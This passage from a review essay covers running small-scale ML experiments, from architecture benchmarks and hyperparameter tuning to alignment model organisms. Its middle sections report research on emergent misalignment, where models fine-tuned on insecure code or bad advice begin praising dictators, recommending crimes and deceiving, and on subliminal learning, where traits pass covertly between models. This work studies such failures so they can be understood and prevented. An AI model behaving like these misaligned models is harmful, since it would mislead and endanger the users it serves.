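In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) use models roughly a thousand times smaller. Their 14 tasks cover forecasting, memory, pattern completion and simple reasoning. They tested decoder-only and encoder-decoder Transformers, Mamba, the older recurrent networks GRU and LSTM, the newer xLSTM, and the echo state network (ESN), a random recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output layer. For each architecture, they chose widths that gave about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trainable parameters. For every architecture except the ESN, they ran each combination of task, difficulty and size 50 times, with 10 seeds at each of five learning rates.

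The table shows average error rates over 10 seeds at medium difficulty, with the learning rate that did best in validation. Models have 100,000 parameters, apart from the ESN, which has 10,000. The guessing column follows from the number of possible symbols.

| Task | Guessing | ESN | GRU | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer (decoder-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copy | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
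| Selective copy | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Induction heads | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Associative recall | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In selective copying, the model must reproduce only the marked tokens, and in the induction task it must continue a sequence that repeats itself. The encoder-decoder Transformer was about as good as the decoder-only one on the first four tasks. But both Transformers did worst at forecasting a chaotic system, where the ESN made almost no error. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues conclude that only Transformers, Mamba and, to a significant extent, xLSTM are suitable candidates for training on large amounts of text. The averages support that order for copying and sorting. But the researchers trained no larger models, so they have no direct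 evidence that these scores predict how well an architecture learns language.

The associative recall results fail the check on known designs. Attention solves this task easily in *Zoology*, but here the decoder-only Transformer gets 84% of answers wrong, about the same as picking one of the seven values in the prompt at random. The likely cause is too little data. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues' generator can produce unlimited new examples, but they trained on only 1,000 sequences at medium difficulty and 100 at small difficulty, for up to 200 passes.

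Difficulty and data therefore rise together. Mamba's average error on simple copying falls from 0.50 to 0.25 when the task gets harder, probably because it gets ten times as many examples, as Bendi-Ouis and colleagues recognize. The error expected from guessing also changes, rising from 0.67 with the small version's three symbols to 0.88 with the medium version's eight. The LSTM's best reported error on simple copying worsens from 0.57 to 0.84, but its average errors are 0.65 and 0.87, so it was close to guessing both times. The apparent decline comes mostly from the larger number of symbols.

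Their chart of each architecture's abilities uses the best of 150 runs (three sizes, five learning rates and ten seeds), which favours designs that succeed only occasionally. If 2% of a design's runs solve a task, 150 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Mamba's best error on the small adding task is 0.01, but its average is above 0.6 at every size. Averages, or the share of runs that succeed, are a better basis for comparing mechanisms.

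The ESN had different advantages: Bendi-Ouis and colleagues tried thousands of settings for it, against five learning rates for each of the others, and its fixed random weights do not count towards a budget of trainable parameters. Its lead on associative recall is therefore weak evidence that the design is better. Its failures on sorting and selective copying are more convincing because they persisted despite the wide search. However, repeating that search at 100,000 parameters would have taken too much computation, so a larger ESN might do better.

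### Whether copying and recall are too shallow

Researchers disagree about whether copying and recall are useful test tasks. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues treat them as prerequisites and argue that it is wasteful to scale up an architecture that fails such basic tasks. Allen-Zhu excludes both because small, shallow models solve them easily. *ZeroS* (2026) describes multi-query recall as a sharp test of how a model routes information, but *Rodimus* (2024) leaves standard Transformers out of its recall comparison because they score perfectly in every configuration.

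Both positions make sense if a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose 99% of strong designs and 80% of weak ones pass a recall test. A pass then favours "strong" by only 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, while a failure favours "weak" by 0.20 / 0.01, or 20 to 1. Such a test is useful for rejecting designs but can't rank those that pass. Gated convolutions, for example, passed the old recall test but were worse at recall in real text. But a failure is this informative only if the training was adequate. Under CogScale's settings, a strict recall requirement would have rejected the Transformer.

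Model size also affects which tasks are useful. With 100,000 parameters or fewer, copying separates most of CogScale's architectures. At the sizes in Allen-Zhu's playground, most designs would probably get near-perfect scores on copying, so ranking them requires a harder task.

A shallow task can even be an advantage for testing theories of mechanism. Arora, Rathi and colleagues could trace how Mamba and the Transformer perform recall because two layers were enough for the task, which left few places to look. Allen-Zhu rejects copying as a way to rank architectures but still uses it to show what a Canon layer contributes.

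### Tasks that favour a preferred mechanism

People who design a task often have their own theory or architecture, and they can favour it without meaning to. Single-query recall made gated convolutions look as good as attention. Mimetic initialization, which sets Mamba's starting weights, was meant to improve recall and performance on longer inputs, but Allen-Zhu found that it had no measurable benefit on his own tasks and often did some harm.

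The same objection applies to the playground. Depo requires exact look-ups in a list of arbitrary pairs, which suits attention, and a suite of only such tasks would always favour Transformers. Allen-Zhu also developed Canon layers using the same tasks that show their benefits.

The playground has some protection against this. Different models do best on different tasks, and on Capo the linear models do much better than the Transformer. In Depo2 each link spans 10 to 14 tokens, so a single Canon layer's four-token window can't contain a whole link, yet Canon layers produce their largest gains on that task. Allen-Zhu reports that later runs on ordinary text, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, matched most of the predictions.

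A group designing its own task can first check that the skill matters in ordinary text, as Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues did when they traced most of a perplexity gap to recall. It can also include a task on which it expects its preferred design to do worse. Before training starts, it can ask someone who holds the rival theory to approve the generator and difficulty settings, and to say which scores would change their mind.

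## Reproducing a large model's behaviour in a small one

Researchers have to know which skill is in dispute before they can design a synthetic task. Alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend, often start only with a worrying behaviour that somebody has seen in a large model and can't explain. Other researchers then train a small model to behave the same way and test explanations on it. They call the small model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

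The group first measures how often the large model shows the behaviour. It also finds a control, which is a small change to the training that makes the behaviour disappear. It then looks for the training that produces the behaviour in a small model with the least compute, and trains matching small models on the control. Next it checks that the small models still give coherent answers, because a damaged model can give harmful ones by accident. It tests explanations by intervening on the small model's internal state, then repeats the decisive interventions in the large model.

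The most important check is whether both models show the behaviour for the same reason, because otherwise an explanation can be right about the small model and wrong about the large one. Similar rates of the behaviour are weak evidence of a shared cause. The evidence is stronger if the same control removes the behaviour in both models, and stronger still if the same internal intervention does.

### Emergent misalignment

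In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that nobody trained the model to do it and does not refer to scale. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect also appeared in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

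In most of this research, a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this worked in three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that researchers train while the original ones stay fixed. LoRA, the usual kind, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

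W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. In a model of width 5,120, a square weight matrix contains about 26 million numbers, and a rank-1 adapter adjusts it with 10,240. Such experiments are cheap. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one fine-tuning run with a rank-32 adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

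### Model size and the original control

Small models may need training data other than insecure code to become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment increased with model size (r = 0.67), and the correlation was stronger with medical training data (r = 0.90).

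Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 13 training sets and a scale on which 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible score. Qwen3 scored 0.24 with 8 billion parameters and 0.20 with 32 billion. These findings are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's, because the two models in which they saw a consistent effect were larger than any of these eight. The two studies' results for code also match. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions.

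Nadaf tried the original control, the security-course data, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the control data. The control nearly removed the effect in GPT-4o but not in the Qwen model, so the small model's misaligned answers probably have a different cause, at least in part.

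Models with the same rate can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception. Researchers who match a small model to a large one by a single rate may therefore be studying a different behaviour.

### Explanations from small models and tests in larger ones

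Experiments on the small models suggested a simple mechanism, in which different training sets cause the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's average internal state during misaligned and aligned answers, and called the difference a misalignment direction. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

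There is evidence of a similar mechanism in GPT-4o itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential one seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and intervening on them could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

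This is the best evidence so far that large and small models become misaligned for similar reasons, because the same kind of intervention works in both directions in each. It isn't conclusive, since researchers decide what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it, and two features that both seem to represent villains may do different things in different models.

Nadaf tested whether such a mechanism is necessary. He had the untouched Qwen model read identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its internal state differed. He then removed those differences throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the differences to the untouched model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. However, the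 removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. That may be why the misalignment disappeared, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about why training on bad advice generalises to other behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a clear limit to the shared direction in larger models. They noticed that the three advice datasets have the same question-and-answer format. They extracted directions from models with 32 billion parameters and varied the format and the content separately.

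| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Changing the subject but keeping the chat format left the direction nearly the same, whereas changing only the format altered it considerably. Li and colleagues also intervened on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. An explanation based on advice datasets therefore can't be assumed to cover insecure code, which Betley and colleagues used on GPT-4o. The models may still share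 a feature like the toxic character, because each direction is an average difference that mixes together everything fine-tuning changed.

Turner and colleagues reported that, in small models, the direction of a rank-1 adapter changes abruptly as misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the set-up on a 14-billion-parameter model, alternating between bad and good financial advice, and found that these abrupt changes did not consistently track misalignment. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then resist further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice misaligned the model again.

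### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. In the best-known experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student", which is a copy of the teacher without the prompt, trains on those numbers and becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

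Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step on any task. If the student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, it can't move away from what the teacher learned. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ_T be the teacher's step, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student minimizes squared error, its step is proportional to

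Δ_S = JᵀJ Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The component of the student's step along the teacher's step is positive or zero. Because the teacher's step reduced its loss on the task, a small student step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the effect and covers only the first step.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same parameters and learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise, so its training includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

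In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 seeds and a network of about 270,000 parameters. The students recognized 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. At each training step, the researchers compared the direction that improved copying with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two directions were almost unrelated but agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from each of those steps, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students copied the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the small agreement that the theorem predicts for the first step continues through training and causes the effect.

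In language models the effect is less reliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals by changing the adapter's rank. For example, when the preference was for wolves, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training, and after training in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

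Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for language models of this size. They found that the teacher's prompt works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the student's change along the vector it had learned removed more than half of its new preference.

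The digit network is a doubtful stand-in for a language model. Both the theorem and the steering-vector account predict that subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, so that finding doesn't favour either. The training method provides better evidence. All the digit students' parameters were trained, but doing the same in Nief and colleagues' language models eliminated the effect. Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent, the method the theorem assumes, did not pass on traits between language models. Passing them on required an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. None of this contradicts the theorem, which sets no minimum size for the effect, but the theorem doesn't explain which traits pass between language models.

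### Introspection in large and smaller models

Some behaviours are strongest in the most capable models, which makes them harder to study in small ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the internal state of one of Anthropic's Claude models as it read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average state for other words. He then added the difference to the model's internal state in a new conversation, where he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

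With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of Anthropic's released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others success did not correlate strongly with capability. Models trained only to predict text often reported thoughts that were not there and did no better with injections than without. Some older models did better when trained to refuse less. Lindsey concluded that training after the initial text-prediction stage strongly affects the result, so the lead of the two Opus models may not be due to scale.

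Later experiments on open models support this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the internal direction responsible for refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspected that the model had learned to deny having thoughts. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, training to imitate good answers did not produce the ability, which first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

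They also traced a circuit in Gemma. Some features respond to an injection and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no". It is unclear whether Claude has the same circuit, because Lindsey did not identify a mechanism. In both cases, models without later training fail, refusal training can hide the ability, and injections work best somewhat past the middle of the network. But a very different circuit could produce all three results.

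### What a null result in a small model shows

A small model may fail to show a behaviour because it lacks the mechanism or, as Gemma's low detection rate shows, because later training hides the ability. A group should rule out experimental failures before drawing a conclusion about mechanism.

The training may not have reached the relevant part of the model. In Domingues and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.001 for misalignment after fine-tuning. Its adapters changed attention in only 16 of 64 layers and did not change the component that mixes tokens in the other 48. The researchers suggest this could explain the result, in which case a different adapter might produce misalignment.

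The training may also be too short. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. Researchers who stop training once the task score levels off could miss the effect.

The test can also differ too much from the training. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves using a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen.

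Measuring rare behaviours also requires many samples. If a model shows a behaviour in none of n independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Nadaf's untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400, which would put its rate below 0.75% if the answers were independent. But they came from only eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the upper limit is higher.

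These problems can remove most of a null result's value as evidence. Suppose one theory implies that 90% of small models have a behaviour, and a rival theory implies that 5% do. If the experiment always reveals the behaviour when it is present, a null result has a probability of 0.10 under the first theory and 0.95 under the second. This gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of the second theory. If the experiment reveals the behaviour only half the time when it is present, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.975, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

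A positive control makes a null result more informative. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives bad medical advice but answers other questions normally, the training worked but its effect did not spread to other subjects. If that result held across several seeds, prompts and adapters, it would be good evidence against a theory that predicts emergent misalignment in models of that size, but not against one that predicts it only in larger models.

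## Running a fair comparison at small scale

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from even a well-designed task if they tune one design better than its rival. Experiments that used the widely spaced learning rates from *Zoology* suggested that Mamba could not solve multi-query associative recall when the prompt was much longer than the model's width. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) tried more closely spaced learning rates, and Mamba solved the task. Its accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and near perfect in a narrow range that the wider spacing could miss. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates, so the wider spacing did not hurt its accuracy.

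Tuning also affects explanations of how Mamba recalls. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that Mamba could not learn associative recall without its short convolution. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments on the multi-query version of the task, a well-tuned one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. Boesch and Wee (*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, 2026) then varied both the convolution and the learning rate in models with about 29,000 parameters. When every model had the same learning rate, the convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 52% to 98%. When they tuned each version separately, it raised accuracy from 87% to 99.9%, so most of the apparent benefit came from the learning rate. Mamba2 never exceeded 17% without the convolution, even with tuning.

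The dispute about Mamba is therefore still open, partly because Boesch and Wee wrote their own version of Mamba2, which trains less well than the official one. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) complicates the dispute further by reporting that state space models recalled well over a wide range of learning rates and that only some hybrid designs needed a narrow one. A group has to measure this sensitivity in its own code.

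### How much tuning small models need

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning is the main reason small models have seemed unreliable guides to large ones. Their evidence concerns scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the size of its training run. They use a standard one:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the constants to their results. The two fractions shrink as p and d grow, which leaves ε, the irreducible error that no amount of scale would remove. The law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, so researchers need good hyperparameters before they can fit it.

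Lourie and colleagues trained Transformers with 4 to 268 million parameters, choosing the learning rate, batch size and five other settings at random for each run. They fitted the scaling law to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions for larger ones. With 4 random configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the bad configurations still added too much noise to estimate one. With 64 the law was clear but its predictions for larger models were poor. They became accurate with 256. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run also made the predictions much more accurate, but a rough law appeared even without this step.

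A larger share of configurations work well for larger models. Loss here is measured in bits per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. If that share is s, the chance that at least one of n random configurations is this good is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Configurations tried | Chance of a good one at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million |
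|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 37 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A margin of 0.1 is wide, since the best scaling law predicted the loss at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004. Measuring losses that precisely takes many more configurations.

The number needed also depends on how many settings matter. Suppose γ independent settings affect the loss, which rises with the square of each setting's distance from its best value. To get within δ of the best loss, every setting must be within a distance proportional to √δ, so the share of good configurations is proportional to δ^(γ/2). After M random configurations, the expected gap to the best loss therefore shrinks as

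gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Two small designs can have the same number of runs and still be unequally tuned if one has more settings that matter. Lourie and colleagues calculate, ignoring variation between seeds, that a search that needs 100 configurations when two settings matter needs about 14 when one matters and 858 when three do. They estimate that the number of settings that matter (γ) falls to one as models grow.

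### Where to put the normalization layer

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the old question of where to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the model to keep them in a steady range. The original 2017 design, post-norm, applies them after each component has added its output to the model's internal state, while the later pre-norm design applies them before each component. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, whose advantage is greatest in deep, expensive models.

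Small models take so little compute to train that a thorough search is practical. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model with an eighth of the parameters takes a sixty-fourth of the compute. The compute for one run with a billion parameters is enough for 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The table applies these ratios to the experiment.

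| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Cost of both, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 0.63 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.00 |

All 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters. Post-norm had four times as many runs at the two smaller sizes because it was harder to tune. The extra search could only help post-norm, which makes its worse results more convincing. The number of layers and attention heads also varied at random, so the comparison didn't depend on a single model shape that might favor one design.

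Before comparing the designs, Lourie and colleagues ran four diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Was the search thorough? | Yes | Yes, but fewer runs came close to the best loss |
| Do good configurations become more common with size? | Clearly | Slightly, and many runs still cluster at a worse loss |
| Do models with equal loss have similar benchmark scores? | Yes | Yes, on the same trend as pre-norm |
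| Does a law fitted at 4 and 34 million parameters predict losses at 134 million? | Very well | Fairly well, though more tuning would probably help |

The first diagnostic relies on how the loss rises around its minimum. If a search has reached that region, its best scores should follow a particular statistical distribution, so a poor match suggests that the search missed the best settings. The third diagnostic tests the assumption that equal loss means equal capability, which justifies comparing designs by loss alone.

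At the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, pre-norm reached a given loss with less compute than post-norm. The prediction for larger sizes depends on whether the two designs are assumed to have the same irreducible error, ε. Pre-norm keeps its lead if they do, but if each has its own ε, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually does better. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm because it was easier to tune throughout and led where the data are most reliable.

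This agrees with what the field concluded from larger models, but the experimenters knew that answer in advance and had to judge how to weigh several signs. They also used the same seeds for every run, so they did not directly measure how much changing the seed would alter the comparison. The experiment is evidence about which design works better, but it doesn't test the usual explanation, that pre-norm gives better-behaved training signals at the start of a run.

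### How extrapolation magnifies small errors

The uncertainty about ε affects any comparison that extends fitted curves far beyond the data. Suppose two fits to the same design, based on different samples of runs, give

Fit A: L = 0.50 + 1.00 × c^(−0.100)

Fit B: L = 0.70 + 0.80 × c^(−0.135)

where c is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Relative compute | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
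| 10 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A group with data up to 100 couldn't tell these fits apart. At a million, they differ by 0.07, mostly because their values of ε differ. If the fits came from rival designs, the group would be choosing between two guesses about a limit that neither design had come near. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but the estimates of ε varied widely. They recommend comparing designs within or close to the range of sizes tested.

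Errors at the ends of that range distort the prediction most. With four evenly spaced sizes and a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales, an error at the largest size shifts the prediction for the next size up by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest size has no effect on it.

### Optimizers and badly tuned baselines

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most language models are trained with one called AdamW, and several groups have reported new optimizers that reach the same loss with half as many tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this advantage to poor tuning of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a 100-million-parameter model.

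They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change meaningfully improved the loss. They defined the speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the rival needs. No rival's speedup exceeded 1.4, and the speedups of the best ones, such as Muon, fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. After the longest training at that size, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and those trained with Muon averaged 67.0%, so the remaining speedup brought no visible gain in ability.

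Using the same settings for every optimizer would have made the comparison unfair. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during that phase.

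Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks with size. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay using rules for how the best values change with model width. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the small model's settings instead, the speedup quickly disappeared as the models grew.

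Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, then for small changes

relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05

and a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, enough to hide the whole speedup. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and describe a full search to check the prediction only for AdamW. If the predictions for Muon were slightly worse, its speedup would look too small. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of training, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. A group that sees an effect shrink with size should check the settings of its largest models before it blames scale. Qiu and colleagues did this by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and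 found no improvement.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often choose training text by training a small proxy model on each candidate dataset with identical hyperparameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in the learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. With a 125-million-parameter model, a web dataset called DCLM did better than a more strictly deduplicated version at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. Since developers will tune the final model for whichever dataset they choose, they need to know how the datasets rank after tuning.

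Tuning every small proxy model would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tried learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. They compared 23 datasets in a project of more than 20,000 training runs, and tuned the larger models separately for each dataset. For all three proxy models, the rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at very small ones.

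They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²k

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the held-out text and k measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose a is 1.0 and k is 30 for one dataset, and they are 0.8 and 10 for another. The first dataset reduces the loss more when η is below 0.02, and the second does when η is above it. At very small learning rates only a matters, and the ranking by a tends to stay the same as models grow.

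The method suits ranking datasets by loss, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on larger models of up to a billion parameters that see each text once. It would be a poor way to test whether a design can learn recall, because a model whose weights have barely changed may not have formed the mechanism yet, and Mamba can fail when the learning rate is too low. Testing recall requires tuning each competing design.

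### A checklist for small-scale comparisons

1. Tune every rival equally. This means searching until more configurations stop improving each design's best result, which may take more runs for one design than for another. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range. CogScale's uneven search, which favoured the echo state network, shows what to avoid.

2. Match parameters and memory, and let each design use the shape that suits it. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's copying test, a Transformer with 150 million parameters scored 100% and a Mamba model with the same depth and width, but only 80 million parameters, scored 0%. Adding layers to bring Mamba to 150 million raised its score to 16%, while making it wider instead raised it to 100%. The matched memory also has to be small enough to make the task difficult. Boesch and Wee gave each design a memory of 1,024 numbers, because in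 wider models every design solved every version of their task.

3. Use several seeds. The winner of a large search is partly lucky, so retrain each design's best configuration with new seeds and compare those results. If runs either succeed or fail completely, report the share that succeed. Boesch and Wee at first thought that letting a model's memory fade over time harmed recall, but the difference disappeared when they used 20 seeds.

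4. Compare whole training curves, using finished runs at several lengths. Lourie and colleagues found a cheap way to do this. They trained each model at a constant learning rate, saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints, and trained a copy of each for 25% more steps while lowering the learning rate. This gives eight finished runs for about 2.1 times the cost of the main run, where training them separately would cost 5.6 times as much.

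5. Report null results with the smallest effect the test could have found. For a difference between averages, the rule of 2.8 standard errors applies, so a standard error of 1.5 points puts this at about 4 points. For success rates, the smallest detectable effect can be very large. Boesch and Wee asked whether reading a sequence in both directions helps a model recall. Three of ten such models succeeded, against one of ten that read only forwards, and the difference was not significant. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, seven of the ten would have had to succeed to reach the usual 5% threshold. A moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed in that experiment, although a later version with better training, in which nine of ten runs succeeded, found no difference between the two either.

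## Checking a small-scale verdict in larger models

A fair comparison of small models can settle which theory is right about small models, but experiments on these proxies alone can't show whether the answer holds for larger models. A claimed "scaling law" also needs checking in larger models because, as König and colleagues point out, it is usually a claim that proxies predict results at scale. Some of these claims have passed the check. One team, for example, accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions fail more often when the training recipe changes along with the model's size. Several groups found that their scaling laws held only for a fixed mix of training text.

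### Planning a confirming run

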